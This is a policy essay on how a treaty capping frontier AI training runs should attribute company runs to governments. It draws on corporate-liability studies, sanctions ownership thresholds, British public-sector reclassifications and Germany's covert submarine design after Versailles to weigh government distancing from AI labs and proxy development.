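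If all four are true, a government that follows its interests will distance itself from its AI companies. The treaty will then reduce the government's influence over them without making a prohibited run less likely.

**Do governments have reason to avoid responsibility?** Any government that values the treaty seems to, even if no court could make it pay, because it wants its rivals to respect the limit. If a prohibited run counts as its own act, other parties can lawfully take countermeasures, and they may resume large training runs themselves. A powerful government may fear this more than an adverse ruling. States break treaties fairly often and little happens to them, and the weak and erratic sanctions that Sykes and Posner describe suggest that such a government could live with a ruling against it. The reason to avoid responsibility is weaker, however, when a prohibited run is unlikely.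 A government that trusts its company to stay below the limit has little to fear from owning part of it, and its shares may be one reason for that trust.

A government can escape responsibility by distancing itself from a lab only if it can cut the ties that the rule counts. It can sell shares and call in loans, but it cannot give up its territory or its power to pass laws. Under a rule as broad as the Outer Space Treaty's, selling its shares would not help. A rule based on what a state could have prevented would also be hard to escape, because a government could be held responsible for failing to supervise. Sykes and Posner come close to such a rule when they discuss Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where employees of private contractors took part in the abuse of detainees. An American army report found that many of these employees had too little training and that the army had not monitored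 them properly. Sykes and Posner think there is a case for holding the United States responsible if the army could have kept adequate control fairly easily.

Domestic law offers some support for the same objection. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, disputes the common belief that firms can avoid liability for others' conduct by outsourcing work or setting up subsidiaries. He thinks respondeat superior, the legal doctrine of employer liability, is still very much in force. But domestic judges and regulators can look behind a contract and enforce their decisions. An AI treaty would have nobody with those powers unless its parties agreed to create such a body. The premise therefore holds for a broad rule that lists shares, loans and similar ties, but fails for one based on territory or on the ability to prevent a run.

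Many governments, including the Trump administration, seem to want closer ties to important technology companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, considers that the United States might nationalise its AI developers, start its own project or form a partnership with private firms. It suggests that centralised development may be crucial for the government to keep control of society and its monopoly on violence. Officials who believed this would accept considerable legal risk to keep the government's ties to a leading developer.

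The best reply is that governments would only have to end the ties on the treaty's list, and other ties might serve them nearly as well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines how a government might concentrate the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) in a single project. It points out that the US president may be able to use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept contracts. If the project took up all the computing power that frontier training needs, this could amount to a ban on frontier runs elsewhere, which would have much the same result as nationalisation without the government owning the companies. A government with such powers could sell its shares and lose little influence. It is therefore convincing that governments would distance their labs where a change of legal form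 is enough, but doubtful that they would do so if it meant giving up real power.

An AI company will probably have few duties of its own under international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that human rights law binds states and does not at present oblige private developers to take precautions against AI as a threat to human existence. But a state can be responsible for its own failures in dealing with people to whom it has no tie. Sykes and Posner describe a case from the 1920s in which a former mine employee in Mexico murdered the American superintendent in front of many witnesses. The police took more than an hour to gather a posse, which failed to catch him although they were on horseback and he was on foot. He went on living nearby, and the police did little or nothing when others asked them to arrest him. A tribunal accepted the American claim against Mexico because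 Mexico had failed to prosecute him, and keeping its distance from the murderer would not have protected it from that claim.

A due diligence duty in an AI treaty would work the same way. Drafters have much more power over this premise than over the other three, since they can add a duty but cannot decide what governments value. Under such a duty, a government that had sold its shares would still have to prevent the run, but with less information and influence. That would be a reason to keep at least the ties that help with supervision. The distancing argument is therefore strong against a treaty that bans only the state's own runs, attributes company runs on the basis of listed ties and contains no further duty, but much weaker against other treaties.

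### Which ties governments would cut

A government facing a broad rule would weigh the value of each tie against its legal risk. A holding like the American stake in Intel would be an obvious candidate for sale if Intel trained frontier models. The stake would make the government responsible for a training run without giving it much power to prevent one. A veto over large training runs would be worth keeping, because the government could use it to avoid a breach. To that extent, a broad rule might do less damage than the distancing argument suggests, since governments would first cut the ties that gave them the least influence.

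Much would also depend on whether the separation was real. In the running example, the government could transfer its one-fifth stake in the company to a foundation whose trustees it appoints, and replace its loan with advance payments for future services. If the chief executive still did what the minister asked, the separation would be cosmetic, because the government would have kept its influence. The separation would be real if the government could no longer get the company to do certain things, or no longer learned what the company was doing.

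Cosmetic separation would have little direct effect on safety inside the company. But it would make the company harder for other countries to understand, because a private agreement between a minister and a group of trustees would replace a visible shareholding. It might also make the other parties more suspicious of companies that really were independent, because they would look the same on paper as those that weren't.

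Cutting formal ties to a company reduces a government's influence more in some countries than in others. A government can sell all its shares in a company and still expect cooperation if companies depend on officials' goodwill, as Milhaupt and Zheng described in China. But a government whose influence comes mainly from a contract or a board seat loses that influence when it gives them up. A broad rule could therefore weaken governments that work through formal ties more than those that work through informal ones. This would not necessarily put the United States at a disadvantage, since American officials also use informal influence, as they did in the NSA's requests about cryptography research. But negotiators on both sides would probably worry that the other government would lose less influence than their own.

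### What real separation does to safety

Real separation would have some benefits. A ministry with no shares, contracts or people in a company is less able to push it into dangerous work, such as rushing to train a military model because a rival seems to be ahead. Separation also keeps a single organisation from controlling the most advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes bringing private developers into a public-private partnership led by the United States and its allies, but acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. It also expects the partnership to be more bureaucratic than market-led development.

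If governments distanced themselves, companies could lose help with security and safety. The same proposal argues that a partnership would allow much better protection against espionage by other states, and higher safety standards than private companies have. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* likewise warns that the private sector may be unable to keep very powerful AI safe and secure. Both works discuss institutions that do not exist, so neither measures how much safer a government's help would make a lab. The point about espionage is still persuasive, because few companies can hold off a determined foreign intelligence service on their own. Theft would also undermine a treaty that limits training, since a country that stole a finished model would benefit from a large training run without having carried one out.

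Separation would also leave governments knowing less about AI companies' most advanced systems. Companies can use these systems internally for a long time before releasing them, and may never release some. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how to govern this internal use, predicts that governments would want to see such systems. It suggests a bargain in which companies accept evaluations and oversight in return for privileged access to government resources. A government that withdrew its resources to avoid responsibility could no longer offer that bargain.

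A government that distanced itself from its labs might still be able to demand information from them by law, depending on the country. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies that trained large models to share their safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, but the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. The American labs that reported their cryptography findings to officials in 2026 did so voluntarily, and it is hard to say whether they would have been as forthcoming with a government that had deliberately cut its ties. Other countries would also lose information, because a government cannot report an accident at one of its labs through an incident channel if it does not know about the accident.

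Whether the gains outweigh the losses is a matter of judgement, because nobody has been able to compare a lab before and after a treaty-driven separation. The losses would probably be smaller where a statute gives inspectors their powers than where oversight depends on contracts and goodwill. A government with such a statute could sell all its shares in a lab without losing its power to inspect it. A government without one could pass it on the same day it sold its shares, provided that the treaty did not treat inspections as a new tie.

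### Whether safety oversight should count as a tie

Safety oversight should arguably count as grounds for holding a government responsible for what a lab does. Inspectors who can halt a training run have considerable influence over the company, and if they let a prohibited run continue, their government has at least tolerated it. The officials who check models may also direct the work, as the NSA's dealings with American labs suggest. If a treaty exempted everything that governments called safety oversight, some governments would soon use that label to cover orders they gave to labs.

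But if oversight counted toward attribution, a government could become responsible for a company's runs by trying to prevent them. Arlen and MacLeod's work on contractors and Hathaway and colleagues' work on rebels both suggest that a cautious government would avoid oversight. Oversight would be lost mainly at independent companies, whose governments have no other listed ties to them and could avoid responsibility by never sending an inspector.

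Hathaway and colleagues propose a legal defence to solve the equivalent problem for armed groups. A state would not be responsible for violations that a group committed against the state's wishes if the state could prove that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It could not use the defence if it had ordered the violation. Their model is *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998), in which the US Supreme Court allowed employers a defence when a supervisor harasses an employee. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered.

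Under an AI treaty, a government would have to show that its inspectors had looked for prohibited runs and acted on what they found. This is fair in principle, but the government would learn only after a breach whether other states accepted its defence. Many disputes between states never reach a court, and a rival that wanted an excuse to leave the treaty would have little reason to accept the defence. A lawyer might therefore still advise a worried minister to keep the government at a distance from its labs.

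A second possibility is to protect the inspectors' records, which would address the problem Arlen identified. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits, according to *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997). Such a privilege limits the use of a company's own audits as evidence against it, so the company can look for violations with less fear of what it may find. In an AI treaty, full secrecy would defeat the purpose, because the other parties would want the records to check compliance. A narrower protection might work. The other parties could use an inspection report to prove that a run took place, but not to prove that the inspecting government controlled the company.

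Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine strict liability with duties. In the scheme they consider most widely useful, a company faces a high penalty for its employees' wrongdoing, and a lower one if it has monitored them, investigated and reported what it found. Even a company that does everything right pays something, so it still has a reason to prevent harm. American sentencing guidelines have followed this general approach since 1991, although Arlen and Kraakman think the guidelines don't give companies enough incentive to monitor and report. A treaty could similarly limit the countermeasures against a government that had discovered a prohibited run and reported it promptly. But Sykes and Posner argue that when states sanction each other, there is rarely anyone who can objectively assess the harm, so it would be hard to agree on how large a reduction the government had earned.

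The simplest solution is probably to leave safety oversight off the list of ties if it has a published legal basis and applies to all developers above a certain size. A government could then inspect its companies without becoming responsible for their runs. Any run that an official ordered would still be attributable to the government under the ordinary rule on instructions, even if the official was a safety inspector. Secret arrangements like the NSA's would not qualify for the exemption, which would give governments a reason to make them public.

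## Evidence that firms and governments restructure around legal tests

No government has yet had to choose between its shares in an AI company and its standing under a treaty, but similar choices have arisen under other legal tests. American companies have faced new liability for occupational disease, pollution and oil spills. Owners have faced sanctions rules that depend on the percentage of shares they hold. The British government has had to respond when official statisticians decided that its powers over certain organisations meant their debts counted as public debt.

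Evidence that an organisation changed its structure because of a legal test does not show that it lost control, and evidence that it lost control does not show that more harm followed. An oil company, for example, can rename its shipping subsidiary and run it exactly as before. A factory can also pollute more without changing owners.

### Small companies in hazardous industries

The best-known evidence of restructuring concerns diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a dangerous substance. A large company that expects claims for such diseases can hand the dangerous task to a small one. By the time the workers fall ill, the small company may have closed or have too little money to pay them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in the United States between 1967 and 1980, when liability grew. They used regressions on the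 entry of small firms to estimate that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%.

That is a large effect, but they counted new small companies, not tasks that large companies had given up. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, showed with a mathematical model that small companies may multiply even if every firm can pay its debts and none tries to escape liability. If liability rises steeply with a firm's output, existing firms produce less, which leaves room for newcomers. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, offer another explanation. A small firm that would go bankrupt after a serious accident never pays the full damages, so it has lower costs and can undercut larger rivals.

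Barney, Edwards and Ringleb later used the same data and found more direct evidence that companies in hazardous industries had stopped doing some of the work themselves. Some large firms therefore probably did shed risky tasks, but the 20% figure is a poor guide to how many.

### Oil companies after the Exxon Valdez

Greater liability can also have the opposite effect. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability for spills and allowed states to set their own rules. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on what a company might have to pay. Industry observers predicted that the large oil companies would leave shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets.

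*Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) explains why a firm might outsource risky work instead of doing it carefully itself. In its example, a firm earns 100 from a risky activity unless there is an accident, which causes damage of 1,000. Careful operation costs 10 and has a 1% chance of an accident, while careless operation costs 2 and has a 2% chance. If the firm does the work itself, it can expect a profit of 79 by being careful and 76 by being careless. A contractor with assets of 500 can pay only about half the damages, so it has less reason to be careful. If it does the work carelessly, the two companies together can expect a profit of 86.

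Contracting out is therefore more profitable if nobody can make the firm pay what the contractor cannot. But the more likely the firm is to be held responsible for the contractor, the more the contractor's carelessness costs it. In the example, contracting out stops being worthwhile once the firm has a 70% chance of having to pay what the contractor cannot. If the damage doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to 57%. A larger penalty can thus lead a firm to take work back, provided the firm has a real chance of being held responsible even when it contracts the work out.

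An AI company would be an extreme case of such a contractor because it would owe the other parties nothing. If the contractor in the example paid none of the damages, contracting out would remain worthwhile until the chance of being held responsible anyway reached 85%. The exact numbers mean little outside the example, but a government would gain more from keeping its distance from an AI company than an oil company does from contracting out, unless other states were very likely to hold the government responsible anyway.

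Brooks tested his explanation against data on crude oil shipped by water within the United States. A group of about 20 large oil companies carried between 27% and 29% of this oil in every year from 1982 to 1989. Their share jumped to 62.2% in 1990 and settled at about 67%. Large companies' tanker shipments in the United States rose by 114% in 1990 and stayed high. In the United Kingdom, where the law had not changed, they rose by 12% and fell back the next year.

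The direction of this change is clear, but its speed is a little puzzling. The Act became law in August 1990, yet the jump appears in the figures for that whole year. The companies' share of American tanker capacity hardly moved until 1993 and reached 42% only in 1996. Brooks points out that fleets take time to change, and companies may have acted before the Act passed. He also cannot separate the effect of larger damages from the effect of a greater risk of being held liable for a contractor, since both increased together.

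Some companies tried to distance themselves from their tankers. Exxon moved its shipping into a subsidiary called Sea-River, although it denied choosing the new name to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. These changes look cosmetic, but Ashland made a real separation by selling its tanker business on the Great Lakes. The same law therefore led some companies to take more control of shipping, others to leave it, and others to change little but the name.

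Ocean shipping offers more evidence of companies splitting up their assets. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. If one of these tankers causes a spill, the owner's other ships are safe from the claims. Much of the increase may have come before the Exxon Valdez accident, so the 1990 Act may not explain all of it. But *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) describes the same pattern in world shipping over several decades, along with a growing separation between ships' legal owners and the people who ultimately own them.

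The oil companies' behavior also tests the worry that liability discourages oversight. In a 1972 case, a Washington State court found enough evidence to hold Standard Oil liable for an independent contractor, largely because the company had given the contractor safety manuals. After 1990, the large oil companies that still used independent carriers nonetheless set up elaborate and costly systems to inspect the carriers' ships, although the ruling might have led a cautious company to give its contractors no guidance at all. They apparently feared a spill more than the risk that inspections would count as control.

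Tankers and barges spilled between 2 and 7 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988, but no more than 1.4 million in any year from 1991 to 1996. Liability probably contributed to the drop, but the Act also required double hulls, and safety standards rose generally. The figures still count against the prediction that tougher liability would fill American waters with dangerous ships.

Flags of convenience let owners register ships in countries with undemanding rules. A VoxEU summary of Vuillemey's work links these flags to an older and riskier world fleet, with ships more likely to be lost at sea. Owners short of money were more likely to use such flags, so some of these ships might have been in poor condition under any flag.

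### When the Supreme Court narrowed parent companies' liability

The strongest evidence on harm comes from a change in the opposite direction, from a broad test to a narrow one. Under the 1980 Superfund law, the US Environmental Protection Agency can make the "owners or operators" of a polluted site pay to clean it up. The law did not specify when a parent company counted as the operator of its subsidiary's factory, and federal appeals courts disagreed. Some held a parent liable if it could control the subsidiary, others if it actually did, and the rest required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud.

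In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests. A parent company would be liable only if it had abused the corporate form or had itself operated the polluting facility. A parent could appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and monitor its performance without becoming responsible for the clean-up. A move from broad to narrow attribution would affect governments in roughly the same way.

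Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2018; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2021) used the ruling as a natural experiment, comparing factories in regions where it had changed the test with factories in regions that already had a narrow one. The data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 factories each. Many of the comparisons were between factories with the same parent, so a parent's general attitude to pollution could not explain the result.

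In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose by about 5–9% at the affected factories compared with the others. The increase was about 17% for subsidiaries of publicly traded companies. Factories with no parent company showed no increase, so some other change in the same regions is unlikely to have been responsible.

The factories did less to prevent pollution. Improvements to production processes, such as modified equipment, fell by 15–17%, while output and employment did not rise. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, which were least likely to be able to pay a large clean-up bill, and in parents close to financial distress. This fits the theory well, because the parent's liability mattered most for these companies.

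The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Each observation covers one chemical at one factory in one year, and nearly 85% of them recorded no ground pollution. Estimates based on so many zeros can depend on how researchers transform the data. Akey and Appel tried a different transformation and got similar results. They also found an increase among factories that were already polluting the ground before the ruling.

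The study does not show companies restructuring. The parents already had subsidiaries and kept their influence over them, but expected to pay less of the clean-up cost under the narrow test. A narrow test can therefore lead to more pollution even when parents keep control. The broader tests had apparently led parents to keep their subsidiaries cleaner and had not driven them all to sell them, which also matters for the distancing argument.

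### Strict liability and toxic spills

American states also differ in how they treat a company's own pollution. Under strict liability, a polluter must pay even if it was careful, while under negligence rules the state must prove it was careless. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) compared states' laws with reports of chemical spills from 1987 to 1995. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987, and 40 had it by 1995.

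States with strict liability had about 40% more injuries from spills than similar states without it, after adjusting for permanent differences between states. Before that adjustment, they had more than twice as many.

The explanation was that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin modelled why states chose their laws, the result reversed, and strict liability appeared to reduce injuries. Among states that had it, injuries fell by about 10% over five years. The size of this benefit is uncertain because it depends on how well the model captures the states' choices. Comparisons of AI treaties could be misleading in the same way. If countries that distrust one another are the most likely to agree on a broad attribution rule, treaties with broad rules may have more violations for reasons unrelated to the rule.

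The findings on small firms are mixed. In the published version, Alberini and Austin (2002) link smaller firms to more releases in states with strict liability, and suggest that these firms may have specialised in riskier processes. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Dangerous work may have moved to existing small companies, a form of restructuring that a count of new companies would miss. This reading is plausible, but the data cover whole states and do not record which company gave work to which, so they cannot confirm it.

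Firms have certainly restructured around legal tests in individual cases. In 1973 the American company Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the Kepone back to it. Pesticide dust covered the factory floor, and emissions occasionally stopped traffic nearby. Life Sciences was worth $32 when the Environmental Protection Agency fined it $3.8 million.

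Allied did not need to own Life Sciences to have leverage over it, because Allied was both its supplier and its customer. A government that supplied an AI company's chips and bought its models would have similar leverage without owning shares.

### Ownership thresholds in sanctions and export controls

Pollution law generally leaves courts to decide who was in control, while sanctions law often sets an ownership threshold. When the US Treasury sanctions a person, it blocks that person's property and forbids Americans to deal with them. Under guidance from 2014, it also treats a company as blocked if sanctioned persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Because the test concerns only ownership, a company in which a sanctioned person has 49% of the shares and chooses the managers is not automatically blocked, although the Treasury can still sanction it by name. British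 and EU rules also consider control.

The best-known case of an owner cutting a stake to below 50% is that of the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned him, his energy and metals group En+, and the aluminium producer Rusal, in which En+ was the largest shareholder. He then cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to just under 45%, and in January 2019 the Treasury removed En+ and Rusal from the sanctions list but kept Deripaska on it.

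Besides a lower shareholding for Deripaska, the Treasury required a majority of independent directors on the En+ board, limited him to 35% of the votes, and made the companies report to it regularly. Because En+ was on the sanctions list by name, it needed the Treasury's agreement to be removed, so the Treasury could obtain changes that the 50% rule does not require.

Critics disputed whether Oleg Deripaska had really lost control of En+. Some of his shares went to VTB, a Russian state bank, and others to a charitable foundation he had set up. Independent trustees received many of the voting rights to prevent him from controlling the company through these shareholders. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions, but senators who wanted to keep them fell three votes short of the 60 they needed. Deripaska's formal power over the company clearly fell, but it is much harder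 to know whether managers stopped caring what he wanted.

The US Commerce Department has had a related problem with its export blacklist, the Entity List. For years, a listed company could often obtain American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the department issued its "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, and described it as a way to close a loophole. Under the rule, exporters are expected to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign and investigate further, but such a stake does not trigger an automatic ban.

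The department suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. It was to return on 10 November 2026 unless the department extended the suspension. The rule had been in force for about six weeks, so it provides little evidence of how companies respond. The episode does show that a government may trade away a rule against evasion when it wants something else from the country concerned.

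A numerical threshold is easy to check but almost as easy to avoid. If an AI treaty attributed a company's runs to any government with at least 10% of its shares, the government in the running example could escape the rule by selling slightly more than half its stake, while keeping its loan and contracts. Lowering the threshold to 5% would cover more governments, but they could still sell enough shares to avoid it. Thresholds work better when another test covers influence that remains below them, as the Treasury's conditions did for En+ and the warning about minority stakes does in the affiliates rule.

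One advantage of a numerical threshold is that a government can stay just below it and remain involved with the company. Under a vague test, such as "substantial influence", the government's lawyers might advise it to withdraw altogether. A clear threshold may therefore lead to more cosmetic separation but less real separation.

### Governments and the public accounts

The closest evidence on governments comes from a dispute about public accounting in Britain. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) decides whether an organisation belongs to the public or the private sector. Following international accounting rules, it bases this decision mainly on whether the government controls the organisation, whoever formally owns it. The debts of organisations it classes as public count towards the national debt. Ministers cannot overrule the ONS, but they can change the government powers on which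 its decision depends.

In October 2015 the Office for National Statistics reclassified English housing associations, which are non-profit landlords that let homes at below-market rents, from private to public bodies. Its reasons included the government's powers to approve sales of social housing, to consent to mergers and closures, and to intervene in an association's management. The decision added about £60 billion of the associations' existing debt to the recorded national debt.

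The government announced at once that it wanted the associations back in the private sector and would give up the powers that prevented this. The Housing and Planning Act 2016 abolished most of the consent requirements with effect from April 2017. Regulations that November also reduced the influence of local councils, in particular by limiting them to 24% of the votes on an association's board. The ONS then reclassified the associations as private.

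There is little doubt that the changes were meant to reverse the ONS decision, because ministers openly said so. They also presented the changes as deregulation, which they might have wanted anyway. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland followed the same pattern. The ONS classed their social landlords as public in 2016, and all three later passed laws that reduced official powers over the landlords.

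The government gave up the powers that counted against it in the accounts but kept others that served its main aims. English associations no longer needed the regulator's permission to sell homes or merge, and only had to notify it. But the regulator still set standards for their finances and management. A 2016 law requiring most associations to cut rents by 1% a year for four years also stayed in force, and rents probably mattered more to the government than a veto over mergers. In 2023 Parliament strengthened the regulator again, with regular inspections and unlimited fines.

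It is unclear whether tenants were worse off as a result. The Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in a council-owned block in June 2017, led to changes in the regulation of social housing in the same period, so it is hard to attribute later improvements or failures to the lost powers.

Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway tracks, was formally a private company without shareholders. In December 2013 the Office for National Statistics announced that it would classify Network Rail as part of central government from September 2014, because new European accounting rules gave more weight to the government's guarantee of the company's debts, which exceeded £30 billion.

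This time the government did not give up control. The Department for Transport began lending to Network Rail directly, so the company no longer needed to sell bonds to private investors, and ministers gained a larger role in its governance. To make the company private again, the government would probably have had to withdraw its guarantee, and lenders would then have demanded higher interest from a railway that depended on public subsidies. Giving up control over housing associations was much less expensive for the government because they could borrow against their homes and rents.

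### How far the findings carry over to AI companies

| Case | Did the structure change? | Did control fall? | Did harm rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous industries, 1967–1980 | Probably, though the number of small firms may overstate it | Not measured | Not measured |
| Oil shipping after 1990 | Yes, in both directions | It rose over the oil that large companies carried themselves | No, spills fell |
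| Factories after *Bestfoods* | Not measured | Parents kept their usual influence | Yes, ground pollution rose by about 5–9% |
| State laws on toxic spills | Possibly, with riskier work at small firms | Not measured | Fewer injuries overall, but more releases linked to small firms |
| En+ | Yes | Formally, yes; in practice, disputed | Not applicable |
| English housing associations | Yes | In part | Unclear |
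| Network Rail | No retreat | It rose | Not applicable |

The finding that organisations restructure is the best supported of the three, and the housing associations show that governments do it too. But the British government knew exactly what it stood to gain, because the debt was in the official figures, the ONS had published its reasons, and another ruling would follow once the law had changed. A government deciding whether to sell its shares in an AI company would be less sure of the benefit. The run it might be penalised for might never take place, the penalty might never come, and other states might refuse to accept that the sale had changed anything. It would probably react more slowly and less fully than the British government did.

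Political blame makes distancing even less attractive. Brooks notes that an oil company's reputation can suffer when a contractor spills its oil, even if the company is not legally responsible. A government could be in the same position after a prohibited run, since rivals are unlikely to care much that it had sold its shares a year earlier. If the government expects blame either way, it has a reason to stay close to the AI company and prevent the run, much as the oil companies took over their own shipping.

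The contrast with Network Rail suggests that a government's choice also depends on how much it expects to lose by giving up control. An ordinary shareholding in an AI company resembles the powers over housing associations, while a classified programme on which the armed forces depend is more like Network Rail. Governments would therefore be most likely to distance themselves from companies they could easily do without, and least likely to distance themselves from the national AI champions that most worry other countries.

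The evidence on control is thinner. En+ and the housing associations both made real concessions, but each had to satisfy an outside body with access to the details. The Treasury could refuse to lift its sanctions, and the ONS could leave the debt in the accounts. More of the separation would probably be cosmetic under an AI treaty without such a body.

The evidence on harm is the hardest to apply. None of these cases shows what happens to safety when a government withdraws from a company it used to supervise. *Bestfoods* is the cleanest natural experiment, but it concerns parent companies that kept their subsidiaries. Factories pollute a little more or a little less each year, whereas a prohibited run is a single large decision, so a 5–9% rise in pollution cannot be converted into a probability of such a run. The incentive does carry over, because a government under a narrow attribution rule,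 like the parents in Akey and Appel's study, could keep its influence over a company while being held less responsible for what the company did.

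## Whether narrow attribution lets states use firms for prohibited development

The parent companies in the *Bestfoods* study gained nothing from the pollution itself, but preventing it became less worthwhile once the law had narrowed. By contrast, a government bound by an AI treaty might want a prohibited training run, since it would get a more capable model while its rivals kept to the limit. If the treaty had a narrow attribution rule, the government could try to have a private company do the run. This would be proxy development, in which a state uses a nominally private firm to do AI work that the treaty forbids the state to do.

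The argument that a narrow attribution rule encourages states to use companies for prohibited development assumes that a government wants a prohibited training run and that a company can carry it out with government help that falls short of the legal test for attribution. It also assumes that the government still gets to use the model and that other states cannot prove the government did more than help. If all four assumptions hold, the treaty restrains governments that train models in their own laboratories but not governments with capable companies.

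A company could plausibly do the prohibited development. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, asks why governments leave some cyber attacks to private hackers. People usually delegate a task to someone better at it, but he thinks states' own military and intelligence services are generally more skilled attackers, so governments must have another reason, such as deniability. In frontier AI, by contrast, companies have most of the skill. Even a government that meant to obey the treaty would therefore pay companies to train its models, so outsiders could infer little from the payments alone.

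### A prohibited run that nobody ordered

Suppose the government in the running example has sold its shares in the company, and the treaty forbids only runs attributable to a state. The company considers a run above the limit. It would cost $4 billion, mostly for chips, and bring in $2.5 billion from private customers. The company would lose $1.5 billion, so it drops the plan.

The government then offers the company four kinds of help:

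- a cheap loan, which saves it $200 million in interest;
- time on the chips in a public data centre at a reduced price, which saves $1 billion;
- free access to health and court records that would have cost $300 million to replace;
- a defence ministry contract that guarantees $800 million for the best domestic model available at the end of the following year.

The loan, chips and data would only let the company break even. With the guaranteed purchase, it can expect a profit of $800 million, so it goes ahead.

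No official has asked for the run. The ministers may know exactly what the company will do, but under the general test of effective control, neither their knowledge nor their help makes the run an act of the state. If domestic law also forbids the run, the government has to make sure nobody prosecutes the company, which may be the only help some governments need to give. Canfil argues that outsourcing is most attractive where private hackers are both skilled and sympathetic, because the state then only has to refrain from prosecuting or extraditing them.

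The wording of the purchase contract could change the legal result. If the ministry demanded performance that only a run above the limit could reach, other states could argue that it had ordered the run. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8 covers private people whom a state recruits or instigates to act as its auxiliaries. A cautious ministry would therefore ask for the best available model and leave the method to the company. But the company might then take the subsidies, stay below the limit and deliver an ordinary model.

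### German submarine designers in the Netherlands

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having submarines after its defeat in the First World War. In July 1922 three German shipyards founded a company called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding", to preserve their knowledge of submarine design. Its technical director, Hans Techel, had headed submarine design at one of the yards. The staff worked in Kiel until 1925, when they settled the company's legal position with the Dutch government and moved to The Hague.

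The shipyards owned the design office, IvS, but the German navy subsidised it. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a historical study that draws on captured German documents, describes how the money reached such projects. From 1923 a naval captain, Walter Lohmann, controlled secret funds of about $30 million, mostly from the sale of scrapped warships. He bought a controlling interest in a Berlin bank and made most of the payments through it. IvS kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz.

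The navy's control over the work seems to have varied. A Rotterdam shipyard built two submarines to IvS designs for Turkey, a paying customer. The navy benefited because the designers stayed in practice and IvS's contracts allowed its staff, many of them former German naval personnel, to help train crews and take part in sea trials. In 1926, Lohmann and another captain, Wilhelm Canaris, arranged for a shipyard in Cádiz, Spain, to build an IvS-designed submarine so that German technicians could train on it and the navy would have a prototype. Under today's rules, the Turkish submarines would probably count as subsidised private business, while the Cádiz arrangement looks much more like state direction. Because Lohmann was a naval officer, the state would be responsible even for the projects he hid from his superiors.

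The navy chose this arrangement with the treaty's wording in mind. Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy from 1928 to 1943, told interrogators after the war that a "civil bureau" in Holland, outside the navy, had developed the submarines (Nuremberg trial transcript, in The Holocaust History Project's *International Military Tribunal "Blue Series," Vol. 2, p. 325*, 1998). Asked whether the navy had tried to fulfil the letter of the treaty while avoiding it, Raeder replied, "That was our endeavor." Naval pilots similarly learned to fly in the year before they enlisted, so that they would not yet belong to the navy. At his trial in May 1946, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project, Raeder still maintained that German designers had been free to help Finnish engineers plan submarines.

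Article 191 of the Treaty of Versailles forbade the construction or acquisition of submarines "in Germany" and did not mention design work abroad. Even if the Allies had treated everything the submarine design firm IvS did as Germany's own conduct, they would still have had to argue that designing a submarine in The Hague breached the treaty. An AI treaty could have the same gap if it banned a state from conducting large training runs on its territory but did not cover runs it commissioned elsewhere.

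Some of Lohmann's activities became public in August 1927, when a Berlin newspaper revealed that he had been subsidising a film company. The reporter thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right and did not realise Lohmann's main business was secret rearmament. According to the CIA study, the German Cabinet put pressure on the newspaper, asked party leaders to keep quiet and retired Lohmann without a court martial, which might have exposed the treaty violations. A Communist deputy correctly told the Reichstag that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. But he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping it prepare an attack on the Soviet Union, and the mainstream press ignored him.

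Britain and France apparently did not react. German Foreign Office records contain no sign that either embassy raised the subject. According to the CIA study, it is more likely that policymakers in London and Paris chose to ignore the affair than that their intelligence services missed it. This is partly guesswork, because British and French government files were not available for the study. The Allies were also no longer in a good position to investigate, because their control commissions had stopped work at the end of January 1927, according to Scherff's *History of the German Navy 1919-1939*.

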